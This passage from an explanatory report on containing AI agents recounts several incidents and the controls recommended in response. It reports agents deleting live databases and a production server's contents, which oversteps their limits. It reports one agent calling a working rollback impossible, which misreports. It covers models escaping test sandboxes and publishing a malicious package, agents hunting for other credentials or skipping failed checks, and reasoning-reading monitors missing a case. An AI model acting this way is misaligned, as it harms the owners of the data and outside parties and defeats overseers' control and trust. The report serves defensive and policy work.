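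PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive then helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion. This suggests that Railway still had a copy that the agent's request hadn't removed, but customers can't plan on that kind of help.

| Case | Missing safeguard | What allowed recovery |
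|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A separate database for development | A rollback that the agent had called impossible |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token limited to the test environment, and backups stored elsewhere | Help from the hosting company |

The lack of a confirmation step may be the least important of Crane's complaints. A confirmation step can catch a slip, but an agent that has decided to delete something may also confirm the deletion. It would be safer for the hosting company to keep deleted data for a week and not let anyone shorten that period with an ordinary token.

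Such accidents continue with newer models. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) reports that in July Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased a finished season, so the show couldn't air.

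Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved, so a company shouldn't design its limits only for attackers. The count doesn't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many ran without trouble. Cyera also sells protection against this kind of harm.

### A closed test with an open connection

The four break-ins covered in Anthropic's September 2026 assessment happened during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated. The Claude models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. An outside partner had built the test environments, and Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says that neither company knew about the connection.

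The incidents involved seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the most worrying one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The first report dated the earliest incident to April 2026, but Anthropic later found one from January.

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and it kept this view even as its assessment of the models changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a task. Blocking network access would have worked whether the models were honestly mistaken or reckless.

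A closed connection also stays closed whatever reasoning a model produces. Anthropic tested some newer monitoring tools on records of the incidents. The tools that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

Anthropic admitted in August that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants its partners to confirm before every test that the sandbox has no outside connection except to the model. It also wants them to ask the model to look for a way out before the real tests begin, under close supervision and with the internet disconnected.

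A company can copy the simplest part of this with a script that runs each time an agent's sandbox starts. The script tries to reach an outside address and a forbidden internal one, and stops the agent from starting if either attempt succeeds. The company should also phrase its instructions to the agent as rules, such as "do not use the internet", rather than as descriptions, such as "you have no internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the description becomes false and may mislead the agent.

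Even a correctly configured sandbox can fail. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic began its review after that disclosure. Unlike the models in these tests, most company agents aren't instructed to break into computers, so the tests are a poor guide to how often an invoice agent would try to escape. But they show that a sandbox, like other software, needs updates and testing, and that important data outside it needs its own protection.

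Better models reduce the danger but don't remove it. When Anthropic simulated part of the Mythos 5 situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

### Blocked agents look for another route

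Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents have misbehaved, and it adapted several of them to explain what its permission checker should block. In one, an agent got a login error partway through a task and searched settings and configuration files for other credentials that might work, without asking for access. In another, a check failed before an agent could release new software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

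Anthropic attributes such behaviour to overeagerness, in which the agent understands what the user wants and treats the barrier as another problem to solve. The PocketOS agent did much the same when its credential didn't work. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often agents respond this way, but they match a pattern Anthropic had already documented in its own models.

Employees also get around barriers, for example by sharing a password when a colleague's account is locked. But trying every route takes them time, and most understand that a refusal may be deliberate, so companies could rely on barriers that had gaps. Suppose a company has closed 19 of the 20 ways to reach a file server. An employee who tries two at random has a 10% chance of finding the open one, while an agent that tries 15 has a 75% chance.

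A forgotten password in an old configuration file was a modest risk when a person had to come across it, but an agent can search every file it can read in seconds. Companies should remove such credentials from the agent's environment before it starts. They should also check that the agent can't use a general-purpose tool to get around a specific limit. OpenAI gives the example of a command line with unrestricted internet access, which an agent can use to bypass controls on individual tools. Zhou and Zhang point to systems that restrict the agent's whole process or its browser traffic, and so can catch actions that checks on tool calls miss.

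Refusals are also useful warnings. A clerk who is refused once has probably made a mistake, but an agent that gets ten refusals from different systems within a minute may be searching for a way around the controls. The company can pause such an agent automatically until someone has looked at the task.

### What the limits cost

Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. For example, a team that gives its agent a new analysis tool may have to copy data into the sandbox, approve another outside address and test both changes.

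The limits also block legitimate work. A supplier may move its invoices to a new web address that isn't on the egress list, or an urgent payment may exceed the daily total. OpenAI recommends that the agent pause and ask for a decision in such cases, and that its operators be able to see which limit stopped the task and what would justify an exception. Temporary exceptions are better than permanent ones, which would gradually make the egress list too long to offer much protection.

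If approval for access takes three days, employees may give the work to an agent on a personal account instead. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed tools. Confidential files then end up in an agent that the company can't see and its controls don't protect. A fast way to request access may therefore protect more data than a stricter list of what is allowed.

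Some harm is possible even when every limit works. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies, which a person must approve before they are sent. The approval limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the sensitive records by then, and they may leak through another permitted route. The only complete protection is to withhold records the agent doesn't need.

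Backups have a similar limit. They can restore a deleted file, but they can't recall a sent email. They also don't include anything that changed after the last copy. If a company backs up its orders at midnight and an agent deletes them at 14:00, the backup can't recover the orders placed in those 14 hours.

### What governments recommended in 2026

The most detailed official advice on these controls is the joint guidance of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced it on 1 May. The guidance asks companies to:

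- put high-risk agents in separate parts of the network
- keep agents from changing their own logs
- prepare a way to return an agent to an earlier, known-good version
- require human approval where mistakes are costly, such as system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records.

The company has to decide which actions need approval, and must not leave that to the agent.

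One of the guidance's hypothetical cases shows why the logs need protection. An agent that installs security updates has write access to every part of the company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the update and deletes the logs, although the insider has no authority to delete them. Without write access to the logs, it could only have installed the update. The guidance also recommends that companies hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

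The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) followed this up on 24 July with advice that included live monitoring and a means of halting agents.

NIST is developing control overlays for AI systems. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, and adapts them for a particular use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* says that the planned overlays will cover single agents and groups of agents. A company could use an overlay to decide which existing controls to apply to an agent and how to adjust them.

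The agent overlays aren't ready. As of October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still lists both agent overlays among its proposed use cases. The page's only downloadable outline, from January, covers predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications.

The joint guidance says that companies should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. Many companies will find this hard to accept. An agent that pays invoices, for example, hardly meets the condition. A company that follows the guidance strictly would let the agent match invoices and prepare payments, but have a clerk make the payments.
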